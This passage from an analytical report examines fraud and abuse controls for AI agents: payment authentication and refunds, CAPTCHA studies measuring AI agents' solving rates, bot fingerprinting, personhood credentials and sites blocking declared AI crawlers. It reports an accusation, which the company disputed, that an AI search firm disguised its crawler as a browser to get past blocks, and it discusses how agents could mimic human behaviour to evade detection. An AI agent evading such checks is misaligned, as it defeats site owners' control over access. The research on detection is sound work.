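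By contrast, credit transfers, meaning payments sent from one bank account to another, had more fraud with SCA than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of payments that banks exempt from SCA. These are mostly transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments that companies make through secure systems, and thieves have little to gain from either.

The exemptions matter for agents, because an agent that needs its user's fingerprint for every purchase isn't much use. Two existing arrangements let a customer give permission once and pay many times:

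- In a merchant-initiated card payment, such as a subscription, the customer passes SCA when setting up the arrangement and the merchant then takes each payment alone. The fraud rate on remote payments of this type was about 0.12% in the second half of 2024, somewhat above the year's 0.091% for remote card payments generally.
- In a variable recurring payment, a British bank customer authorises a provider to take payments within set limits. Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK system for starting bank payments from outside apps, reports lower fraud on these than on single payments.

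Spending limits may well make delegation safer, but the fraud figures don't prove it, because people use the two arrangements for different things. British customers, for instance, often use the second to move money between their own accounts. The figures support testing capped permissions for agents more than relying on them.

### Why deceived customers pass identity checks

Strong customer authentication (SCA) checks that the account holder is the one making a payment. It doesn't prevent authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the account holder into sending the money, because the password, phone and fingerprint are all genuine. In the EEA, manipulation of the payer accounted for 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The ECB (2025) describes SCA as still effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, while other kinds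 are growing.

Fraudsters also defeat the check itself by tricking people into reading out one-time passcodes, which they use to load a stolen card into a digital wallet. UK Finance names this as a common way of committing remote card fraud.

Britain's statistics divide push payment fraud into two groups, and the division shows what a check on the payee can do. In the first group, the victim means to pay someone real, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. In the second, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster, as in fake sales, bogus investments and romance scams.

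The largest British banks introduced payee-name checks in 2020. The bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch. Summed across UK Finance's categories, losses from redirected payments fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025, while losses to dishonest payees rose from £299 million to £437 million.

That is roughly the pattern we would expect if name checks worked and fraudsters adapted. A check can flag a payment meant for "Smith Solicitors" that is going to an account in another name, but a fake shop can pass by opening an account in its own name. The timing fits less well, because redirection losses rose between 2020 and 2021, just as the big banks were introducing the checks. UK Finance also credits publicity campaigns and payment warnings for later falls. Euro-area banks had to offer similar checks by October 2025,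 too late to affect the joint European figures.

Dishonest payees also get around checks for unusual behaviour by asking for small payments first. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments. Purchase scams averaged £671, an ordinary amount for many people to spend on a phone or a holiday deposit.

An agent shopping for its user could pay the same fake shop. Its signature would be valid, its user would have approved the budget, and the payee's name would match the account. None of the degrees of verification described earlier would stop that payment. A cap on payments would limit the loss, and a delay before paying a new seller might give somebody time to notice the fraud.

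### UK reimbursement since October 2024

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who fall for push payment fraud. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, for domestic payments of up to £85,000 claimed within 13 months. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the receiving bank has more reason than before to care whether a new customer is a thief.

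The rule has done well at compensating victims. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that over the rule's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. However, the rule covered only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims.

UK Finance counts a wider set of payments, including international ones and those by larger companies. On that measure, victims got back 56% of their losses in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's latest figure, 65% for the first half of 2026. The share has risen steadily, but by much less than the 88% figure would lead one to expect.

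Refunds have not reduced the fraud. Push payment losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. In the first half of 2026 they reached £316 million (coincidentally the same sum as the refunds above), 22% more than a year earlier. These figures imply losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025 and £317 million in the second, so losses seem to have jumped in late 2025 and then levelled off.

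Refunds may make people less careful because they expect to get their money back. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for customer carelessness, which is mildly reassuring. But a bank has to show that the carelessness was serious, so the figure doesn't measure how many people became slightly less suspicious.

Another worry is displacement to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to sharp rises in fraud by international transfer and by transfer within the same bank. UK Finance's figures confirm the rises:

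| Payment type | Lost in 2023 | Lost in 2024 | Lost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments (mostly covered) | £380.2m | £384.2m | £460.9m |
| International (not covered) | £25.9m | £49.9m | £69.6m |
| Within the same bank (not covered) | £2.6m | £6.7m | £9.2m |

Displacement probably explains only a small part of the rise in losses. The two uncovered payment types account for about £22 million of the £92 million increase in 2025, while Faster Payments, which banks now have to refund, account for £77 million (losses on other payment types fell slightly). International losses also nearly doubled in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months, although some fraudsters may have switched to international payments ahead of the rule.

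### What before-and-after figures can prove

A fall in fraud after a new control is introduced doesn't show what would have happened without the control. Sometimes the fall itself disappears when the figures are revised. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported a 20% drop in push payment cases for 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection and greater public awareness. The 2026 edition of UK Finance's statistics has 231,474 cases for 2024 against 232,427 for 2023, a drop of less than half a per cent. It also raises the figure for 2024 losses from a little over £450 million to £484.0 million.

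Delays in recording fraud also make the figures harder to interpret. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realise what has happened. Some losses in the 2025 figures therefore began before the refund rule existed. The rule also gives victims a new reason to report, which would raise recorded cases even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

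Large, lasting changes in a specific type of fraud are more convincing evidence that a control worked. Counterfeit card fraud collapsed while other card fraud didn't, and chips specifically make cards harder to counterfeit, so there is little doubt that they caused much of the fall. The evidence that payee-name checks reduced fraud is similar but weaker. The figures on refund rules show who bears the loss much better than they show how much fraud there would have been without the rules.

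A platform that restricts agents could get better evidence on spending caps at fairly low cost by applying one to a random half of its agent accounts for three months and comparing fraud, complaints and abandoned purchases in the two halves. It would still need to check whether fraudsters had moved to another platform.

### How far each kind of payment can be undone

A fraud victim's chance of recovering money depends heavily on how it was sent. A customer who paid by card can dispute the payment and ask for a chargeback, in which the card network reverses it. The customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant, but the merchant can contest the claim. With a euro direct debit, the payer can demand the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and the recipient can send the money on just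 as fast.

| Payment | What the payer can ask for | Usual deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Chargeback for fraud or missing goods | About 120 days | The merchant can contest it |
| Euro direct debit | Unconditional refund | 8 weeks | After 8 weeks, refunds cover only payments that the payer never authorised |
| UK instant transfer | Refund if deceived, up to £85,000 | 13 months | Excludes payments abroad |
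| Euro instant transfer | Refund if unauthorised | 13 months | A deceived payer often gets nothing |
| US debit card or electronic transfer | Refund if unauthorised | 60 days from the statement | A deceived payer often gets nothing |
| Stablecoin | Usually only what the recipient agrees to return | None | No bank has a general duty to refund |

The American row comes from Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief uses a lost or stolen debit card, the customer is liable for at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days of discovering it. After that, their liability can reach $500. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, they can be liable for everything the thief takes after those 60 days that prompt notice would have prevented. Card networks go further than the law and promise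 customers zero liability for unauthorised payments.

Whether a victim is protected depends on whether the transfer counts as "unauthorised". Regulation E generally protects someone who is tricked into revealing a passcode that the fraudster then uses to make the transfer, but not someone who is persuaded to make the transfer themselves, even when the lie and the loss are identical.

Agents make that distinction harder to apply. Under Regulation E, when a customer gives someone else a card or login, that person's payments generally count as authorised, even if the customer didn't want them, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group for American retail banks, warns in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that customers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. British law has a similar gap. In *What new rules for agentic AI in payments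 might look like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has approved the budget but none of the individual purchases, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised.

Chargebacks would cover only some of an agent's errors. If the agent buys from a fake shop and nothing arrives, the user can dispute the payment, but if it orders the wrong size of shoe from an honest shop, the user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

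Paying with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, could leave users without even the protections that cards offer. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but the payer ordinarily has no right to make them do so. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a stablecoin to avoid the card fees that merchants pay, which help fund those protections. Banks earn money from cards, so they have an interest in this argument, but it seems right. A regulator could require agents to use a reversible payment method for any seller the user hasn't paid before.

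Refunds are also different from recovery, as Posner's criticism of Calabresi implied. UK Finance's 65% includes money that banks paid out of their own funds, so it overstates r in the gate formula. In Europe, fraudulent credit transfers came to about €2.5 billion in 2024 and recorded losses were about €2.2 billion, which suggests that banks recovered roughly 12%. The true share could be noticeably different, because losses and frauds don't always fall in the same year. Setting r to 0.12 instead of the invented 0.3 would raise the harm prevented by the example payment gate from $336,000 to about $422,000.

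### Banks as a bottleneck for spam

Spam is a test case for payment controls aimed at the seller. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected spam over three months, visited the websites it advertised and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, replica goods and software. They then traced which bank had received each card payment.

Spammers used huge numbers of web addresses and could replace one for a few dollars, but only three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer who loses a bank has to find another that will accept a dubious business, fill in its forms, pay its fees and wait. The researchers concluded that payments were the most vulnerable part of the trade, and suggested that Western card issuers could refuse certain transactions with the banks involved.

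*Priceless*, by Damon McCoy and colleagues (2012), examined what happened when brand owners and card networks put pressure on those accounts. Investigators bought counterfeit products, identified the merchant accounts from the payments and complained to the card network. The network passed each complaint to the merchant's bank, which faced fines if it kept the customer. Sustained complaints badly disrupted sales of counterfeit software, and one seller wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

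The sellers responded by moving to other banks, disguising what they were selling and screening orders to keep out investigators. Pressure on a few accounts for a few weeks would probably have achieved little. But each replacement account cost far more than a web address, so persistent complaints could make the business unprofitable. This control was enforceable in a different way from the chip, because it made evasion more expensive without making it impossible.

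For agents, the result supports restricting who can receive money as well as who can send it. A fraudster can run a thousand unverified agents that pay with a thousand stolen cards, but someone still has to collect the proceeds. Restricting recipients helps less if sellers take stablecoins, which don't require a merchant's bank. The study was also about people selling real, though illegal, goods to willing buyers. A thief who needs an account for only a day may find one more easily than those sellers would.

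### Who pays for the fraud

A bank that has to refund a £1,000 fraud has more reason to spend £50 preventing it than a company that hosts the fake advert and loses nothing. Shavell's theory of liability predicts this, and the history of payment controls gives it some support. American shops bought chip readers in large numbers once they faced the cost of counterfeit cards. Merchants' banks closed spammers' accounts to avoid fines. European banks that skip SCA take on liability for unauthorised payments, and they seldom use the exemption for credit transfers they judge to be low-risk.

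The distribution of losses does not prove that liability affects fraud rates. In the EEA in 2024, customers bore about 85% of fraud losses from credit transfers and 38% of those from cards, yet the fraud rate by value was about 0.001% for transfers and 0.033% for cards. This is the reverse of what we would expect if only liability mattered, but the two rates are hardly comparable because transfers include very large company payments that criminals rarely target. Comparing countries would be fairer, since banks' share of card losses ranged from over 80% in Ireland to a few per cent elsewhere, but the EBA and ECB warn that reporting practices may also differ between countries.

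Liability also only helps if it falls on someone who can prevent the fraud. British banks pay most of the refunds, yet by UK Finance's count 66% of push payment fraud cases in 2025 began online, often with a social media post or a marketplace listing. Those cases tended to be small and made up 32% of losses. UK Finance wants marketplaces to verify sellers, and it wants technology companies to help pay for prevention. It represents the banks, so it has an interest in shifting responsibility to others. But in a trial with one large platform, sharing the banks' intelligence raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, which suggests that platforms could catch more than they do.

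A regulator that restricted agents' payments but not their listings would therefore rely on banks to catch fake sellers only when the buyer pays. The marketplace sees the listing earlier and can remove it before anyone pays.

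## What experiments show about telling software from people

Since the early 2000s, many websites have given visitors a small test before they sign up or post, which people should pass and software should fail. A marketplace, for example, can use one to keep out fake listings, since it can't ask a bank who is behind them. For over fifteen years, researchers have measured how well these tests work, and the results have steadily worsened.

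### Why CAPTCHAs worked for a while

Luis von Ahn and colleagues introduced the term CAPTCHA in 2000. It is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The test has to be easy for people, easy for a computer to generate and mark, and hard for a computer to solve. A computer can mark a puzzle it couldn't solve because it starts from the answer. It picks letters, distorts them into a picture, and compares what the visitor types with the original letters.

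A test for telling software from people works only while nearly everyone can do the task and software can't. Reading distorted letters was such a task in 2000. Once software could read them, sites asked people to pick out objects in photographs instead, and later to solve puzzles that involve rotating, counting or matching things. Sites could also distort the letters further, but past a certain point people can't read them either.

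### The price of a human answer

Spammers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs instead of waiting for better software. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) bought answers from eight services that passed the puzzles to low-paid workers. For about five months, they submitted puzzles taken from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA, one every five minutes.

The CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. The median answer took 14 seconds, and seven of the eight services got 86–89% right. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010. At a typical retail price of $2 per thousand, a correct answer cost about a quarter of a cent, which was in effect the price spammers paid for a free email account protected by a CAPTCHA.

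Software struggled to compete with paid human solvers. The researchers estimated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand puzzles. The website would probably have changed its puzzle long before then. Changing the puzzle was a good defence when each program could handle only one kind. A general-purpose AI model can attempt kinds it has never seen, so a site now gains less by switching.

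The researchers still thought CAPTCHAs were worth having. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about the study, quotes a passage calling them a "low-impact mechanism" that adds friction to an attacker's business, so sites need their more expensive defences less often.

### People and bots in 2023

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues asked 1,400 people to solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use, and compared the results with published figures for bots. People took between 3.6 and 42.7 seconds on average, depending on the type of CAPTCHA. In the comparison with bots, people were 50–85% accurate, while bots were 85–100% accurate and mostly above 96%.

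The bots were also significantly faster on every type of CAPTCHA except reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, which took people 18 seconds and bots 17.5. People took 22 seconds when the puzzle came up during a more natural task, such as creating an account.

The comparison is rough because the bot results came from other papers and other puzzles, and because "accuracy" on distorted text meant how often participants agreed with each other. Even so, a test can't screen out software if software passes it more often than people do.

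### AI agents on newer puzzles

Those bots were mostly programs built for one kind of CAPTCHA. Since 2025, four studies, two of them by largely the same team, have tested general AI models that look at a screen, click and drag:

- Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, made 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as clicking icons in order or counting dice, and tested nine models. Each agent went through the 20 types once, so the top score of 40% probably means eight puzzles.
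- Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, designed 27 new types, many of them with moving images or shadows. They made 519 puzzles and tested six models.
- Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), tested eight models on ten types, including distorted text and sliding a piece into a gap.
- Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, reused the 20 types from Open CaptchaWorld and made 4,000 new test puzzles. Their human score comes from only two people.

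| Study | Date | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | May 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% (OpenAI o3) |
| Liu and colleagues | February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Not reported | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 94.1% | 69.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

The scores of 5.9% and 90% are only four months apart, and most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their puzzles. Liu and colleagues tested each candidate type on a small trial set and kept it only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the puzzles and people solved more than 90%. That is a sensible way to build a defence, but it doesn't show how well agents do on the CAPTCHAs that websites already use. In the same paper's tests of older types, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked out the right animal every time and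 solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, a type that o3 had failed a year earlier.

Song and colleagues kept the test types that models could solve, including distorted text, which four of their eight models read perfectly. For eight of the ten types, they also ran a stricter version in which the recorded clicks and drags had to support the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's score on those types fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45.0%. Without a human score under the same rules, nobody can tell how many people would also fail, or whether the stricter check restores the gap between people and software.

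Agents are improving quickly on the 20 puzzle types two of the studies share. The best score rose from 40% to 69.2% in sixteen months, although the puzzles and the software around the models differed. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small open model on these types, which raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. The starting score was low in large part because the model never submitted some of its attempts, so that score is a poor measure of what the model could recognise.

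Companies have released much stronger models since these tests, and none of the four papers covers the ones from autumn 2026, so it's safest to treat all the agents' scores as lower bounds.

Liu and colleagues argue that the cost of running AI models also protects their puzzles. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122 for 135 puzzles, or roughly $390 per puzzle solved. But Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 for $6.50 and solved 3.2%, or about 39 cents per puzzle solved. Both are far above the quarter of a cent that a human answer cost in 2010. So even if no AI model could solve a site's puzzles, the site would still be exposed to the same hired workers.

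### Recognising agents by their traces

A site can also study the traces that every visit leaves, without setting a puzzle. A browser fingerprint is the set of details a browser reveals about its computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint records how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. Seven agents, among them ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed about 1,000 sessions, and 56 undergraduates completed 546 in total. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify whether each session came from a person or an agent, and which agent.

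The classifier's F1 score combines how many of its labels are right with how many sessions of each kind it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details, 0.999 using behaviour and 1.0 using both. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

These scores are less reassuring for a real website. The researchers tested the classifier on a fifth of the sessions, which would include only about 109 human ones. Zero mistakes in 109 sessions is still compatible with a false block rate of up to about 2.7%, or 27,000 wrongly blocked visits per million human visits. Each student also completed several sessions, so some students may appear in both the training and test data.

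Behaviour also varies with the task. When the classifier was trained on shopping and forum sessions and tested on flight bookings, its score from behaviour alone fell to 0.63. Adding browser details kept the score at 0.93 or higher, whichever task the researchers left out of training. The classifier can't identify an agent that wasn't in its training data, though it might still detect that the visitor doesn't behave like a person.

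The time needed for detection limits where the method is useful. With both kinds of data, accuracy levelled off after about a minute. Most agents took up to three minutes to finish a task, so a site could step in before an agent confirms a booking. A scraper may need only a second to fetch a page, so it would have the text before the site could reliably identify it.

Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. The agents they studied made no apparent effort to pass as people, and the signals that identify them would weaken if developers made agents behave more like humans. Honest operators have little reason to do that, especially if they can sign their requests instead. Over time, trace detection may therefore catch mostly honest operators' agents, which are the least important to detect.

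### The burden on people

If an honest visitor's time is worth $10 an hour, an 18-second puzzle takes up 5 cents' worth of it, about twenty times what a spammer paid for a correct answer in 2010. A test can still be worthwhile if it stops enough abuse.

CAPTCHAs are much harder for some people than for others. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) reported that people found audio versions particularly hard and that non-native English speakers were generally slower. Of the 14 million CAPTCHAs it examined from one week on eBay, nearly 1% were audio, which would be close to 140,000. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of reCAPTCHA with more than 3,600 users, found that education level directly affected solving time.

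Newer puzzles may widen these differences. The 98.8% human score in Next-Gen CAPTCHAs came from people with a computing background. Eight people without that background solved 85.2% of the puzzles, and a participant in their eighties solved two-thirds. The publishing gate in the earlier invented example turned away 5% of honest posts. If a puzzle turned away 15% of them, it would have to stop about 61% of harmful posts, including those by hired solvers, to break even.

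If people could retry, fewer would be blocked by mistake, but software would also pass more often. At one stage of its training, Zhang and colleagues' small model solved 70.5% of puzzles on the first attempt and 86% within five attempts.

Blind people need an alternative to visual puzzles, and people with a tremor have difficulty dragging pieces into place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people more, but they report no results for disabled participants. Trace detection doesn't require visitors to do anything, but it may also disadvantage disabled people. The FP-Agent classifier was trained on human traces from students, and someone who dictates text or navigates with a keyboard and screen reader leaves different traces from a student using a mouse.

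AI agents make this problem worse for blind customers, who may use an agent because the website is hard to use. A test for software then blocks the tool that made the site usable. If the customer has to step in and solve the puzzle, they face the original obstacle again.

### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing the test with a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person. They reasoned that software may imitate a person on a screen but can't go to an office in person or break modern cryptography.

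An issuer, such as a government, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person would then store the credential on a device. When a website asked for it, the device would prove that the credential was valid without revealing whose it was. It would also give each site a different, permanent pseudonym for the person. The design is meant to stop the issuer and the sites from tracing the person's activity, even if they shared their records.

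The credential would limit how many accounts one person can open. It wouldn't show whether a person or an agent was clicking, because the holder could let an agent use it. For a restaurant site, the limit is arguably more useful than a CAPTCHA, because a cap on bookings would be much harder to evade and it needn't matter whether an agent made them.

Privacy is the obvious objection. Even if nobody can trace a credential's use, the issuer has to know who applied, and might hold identity documents or biometric data. A site can also undo the anonymity by asking for an email address. Once most people have a credential, sites may require one for things that people can now do without it, such as reading the news. A government that issues credentials could then keep a critic off much of the internet by refusing to issue them one.

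Others would lose access without anyone intending it, because they have no identity papers or suitable phone, or have good reason to avoid their government's offices. Adler and colleagues recognise the problems of unequal access and issuers' power. Having several issuers would help with both, but each extra issuer lets a person collect another credential, which weakens the limit on accounts.

People could also rent out their credentials, much as workers sold CAPTCHA answers. The price would presumably be far higher, because each person has few credentials and would lose future access if banned. Nobody knows how much higher, because the credential system is only a design. Mistaken bans would also be more serious, since the person couldn't just open a new account, so the site would need a working appeals process. It seems reasonable to try requiring credentials for bookings or new forum accounts,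 with another route for people who have none, but not to require them for reading public pages.

### Where a test still raises the cost

A test deters an attacker only if passing it costs more than passing is worth. Current prices for human answers may differ from those of 2010, but for some online actions the gap between the cost and the value of passing is so large that the price change hardly matters.

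Payments benefit least from tests that tell software from people. The average loss from remote purchase fraud in Britain was £132 in 2025, so a thief would pay even 39 cents to pass a test. A test does nothing against push payment fraud, because a human makes the payment. A CAPTCHA might still slow down someone who tries thousands of stolen card numbers to find the few that work, because each attempt is worth very little.

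Tests are better suited to publishing, at least against bulk abuse. If a spam comment earns its author a tenth of a cent, a test that costs a quarter of a cent to pass makes it unprofitable. It won't stop a seller who pays $5 for a fake review. The test probably works best at account creation, where a spammer has to take it hundreds of times but an honest person only once.

Whether a small charge deters abusive bookings depends on what the attacker gains from them. It could discourage someone from holding dozens of free restaurant tables just in case, but not someone who expects to resell a concert ticket for $50 more than it cost.

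The cost of scraping a site protected by puzzles depends on how many pages each solved puzzle opens. At a quarter of a cent per puzzle, a crawler that wants ten million pages would pay $25,000 if each puzzle opened one page, but only $25 if each opened a thousand. Requiring a puzzle for every page would therefore deter some crawlers, but readers would also have to solve one for every article. Few sites could do that and keep their readers, so most need another way to recognise crawlers.

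## What web measurements show about restrictions on scraping

Sites recognise crawlers mostly by the names they send and their network addresses. In 2026, two research teams each measured how often popular sites refuse automated visitors and tested what happens when the same visitor gives a different name. Scraping can cause several quite different kinds of harm, and whether those refusals are worthwhile depends on the harm they prevent.

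### Load, lost visits, copying and personal data

Server load is the easiest harm to measure. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of the traffic that took the most resources to serve, because crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from its central servers. Human readers tend to open popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them.

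Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said in 2024 that one faulty crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it over $5,000 in bandwidth. At that rate, about 7 cents per gigabyte, sending a 100-kilobyte page would cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The scraping row in the earlier invented example used a loss of two cents per harmful page, almost 3,000 times as much. A site can deal with the rare expensive crawler by capping requests per minute, and most of the damage ends when the crawler stops. If the site can identify the crawler's operator, the operator can also pay the bill.

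Scraping can also reduce a site's visits and the income from them. A search engine sends readers to the pages it crawls, but an AI answer may replace the visit. Across Cloudflare's customers' sites in June 2025, Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, OpenAI about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, since some apps don't send sites information about where a visitor came from. They also don't measure lost income, because nobody knows how many people who read an AI answer would otherwise have opened the page. A later licence fee could make up for lost income, but it couldn't help a local newspaper that had already closed.

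Copying is harder to undo. *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker's announcement of Cloudflare's new AI settings, describes training data as "permanently absorbed" into the model. A company can delete its stored copy of an article, but it generally has to retrain the model to remove the article's influence. The owner still has the original, though, and may be content with payment.

Nobody can recall personal data once it has spread. In 2021, somebody posted the phone numbers and other details of 533 million Facebook users, which scrapers had gathered through a feature for finding friends. Facebook could fix the feature but couldn't get the data back from everyone who had downloaded it. Restricting scraping is therefore much easier to justify for pages that hold private individuals' details than for pages of recipes.

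### Which bots follow robots.txt

A robots.txt file lists, in plain text, which crawlers should stay out of which parts of a site. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, for example, a site names GPTBot and disallows every page. A crawler is supposed to read this file before fetching anything else, but the file can't stop one that doesn't.

Compliance varies by type of bot. Taein Kim and colleagues, in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), changed the robots.txt file on their university's websites and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that most large companies' training crawlers complied, though ByteDance's clearly did not. Compliance is much harder to judge for bots that pose as ordinary visitors, so these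 results may overstate how often scrapers comply.

Google's bots differ in whether they follow robots.txt, according to a summary by PPC Land. Common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always follow it when they crawl automatically. Special crawlers, such as the one for Google's advertising business, may ignore it, depending on the agreement for that product. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user asked for the page. These fetchers include Google-Agent, the name used by agents that browse and act from Google's servers.

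Google's reason is fair for a single page, since browsers don't check robots.txt either when someone clicks a link. It is less convincing when a user asks an agent to compare every hotel in Lisbon and the agent fetches 400 pages from one site, which puts about as much load on the site as a crawler would.

### How sites treat agents that give their names

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested how sites respond to 15 declared identities. They started with the 10,000 most popular domains on a list from 18 October 2026. Many of these didn't send a web page to an ordinary Chrome browser, and others were national versions of the same site, which left 4,705 sites. The team collected up to three pages from each.

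The researchers requested each page 18 times within a minute or two, using the same software and the same university network. Fifteen requests tested identities that differed from Chrome only in the user agent line, except for one that kept Chrome's name but asked for a simplified text version. The other three requests used Chrome's name and came at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded, so a site that was down for everybody didn't count as refusing agents.

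| Name sent | Sites refusing, top 10,000 | Sites refusing, ranks 10,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A research bot nobody had heard of | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Assistants acting for a user (ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User) | 17.7–21.2% | 7.8–10.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Training crawlers (GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot) | 25.3–27.8% | 19.7–22.1% |

Only 0.5% of the popular sites refused the same software when it identified itself as Firefox, so about one in five refused a visitor because it gave the name of an AI assistant. For ChatGPT-User, the refusal rate was 16.0% from a home connection and 11.9% from an Australian data centre, although the team tested only homepages from those places, on a smaller sample. The one-in-five figure therefore describes popular sites visited from one university better than the whole web.

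Cloudflare and Akamai, which runs a similar network, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the sites using Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused ChatGPT-User, compared with 0.9% and 27% of those using Cloudflare. Akamai's customers seem to block automation in general, while Cloudflare's seem to block bots whose names they recognise.

However, every AI name in this test was false. A request that claimed to be from ChatGPT came from a university address, which a site could check against the addresses that OpenAI publishes. The false Googlebot did about as badly as the false assistants, and sites have long rejected fake Googlebots. Chen and colleagues then asked Anthropic's real fetcher for 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77% of them, and sites blocked only 2%. Most of the sites apparently objected more to the unproven claim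 to be Claude than to Claude itself, though the team tested only one company's fetcher this way.

Anthropic's fetcher itself skipped another 14% of those pages because of robots.txt or some other opt-out. Anthropic evidently honors at least some site owners' opt-outs even when a user requests the page, whereas Google generally doesn't.

A site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether the site will block an AI assistant. Of the refusals the three assistants received, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow them, and 62% of the sites that did disallow an assistant served it anyway. An operator that obeys robots.txt therefore misses pages it could have retrieved, and is still refused by sites that didn't disallow it.

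To see how this affects users, the team had six AI models answer two requests about each page, once from the version the agent received and once from the browser's version. For the 38 refused pages in this test, the answers differed materially in nearly every case, and the rate of such differences was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between answers from two ordinary visits. This is unsurprising, since the models had only a block page to read. The models were also small or old by late 2026, and a better agent might look elsewhere or tell the user that it couldn't open the page. But the user would still be worse off if the refused page was the best source.

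Altered pages are rarer but harder to notice. Depending on the AI name, 3.2–4.6% of sites sent a different page from the one Chrome received, but 2.9% also sent the unknown bot a different page. One major news publisher sent every AI name a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it did not send to browsers or the false Googlebot. A user who asked an agent to summarise that article could not know that part of it was an advert.

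### The incentive to pose as a browser

An operator can avoid many of these refusals by changing the line of text that names the client. When Chen and colleagues' simple client sent Chrome's name instead of an AI name, 61% of the refusals disappeared (69% from the home connection). Running a real browser avoids more of them. Among sites that admitted a real Chrome browser, 19.3% refused it when it sent the name ChatGPT-User. In the gate formula, blocking by name has an enforceability of about 0.39 against a scraper that changes only that line, and close to zero against one that also runs a full browser.

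The scrapers that sites most want to stop have the most reason to lie about their names, so blocking scrapers by name increasingly catches honest operators. Some large companies may also disguise their scrapers. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of switching to an ordinary browser's name when sites blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this.

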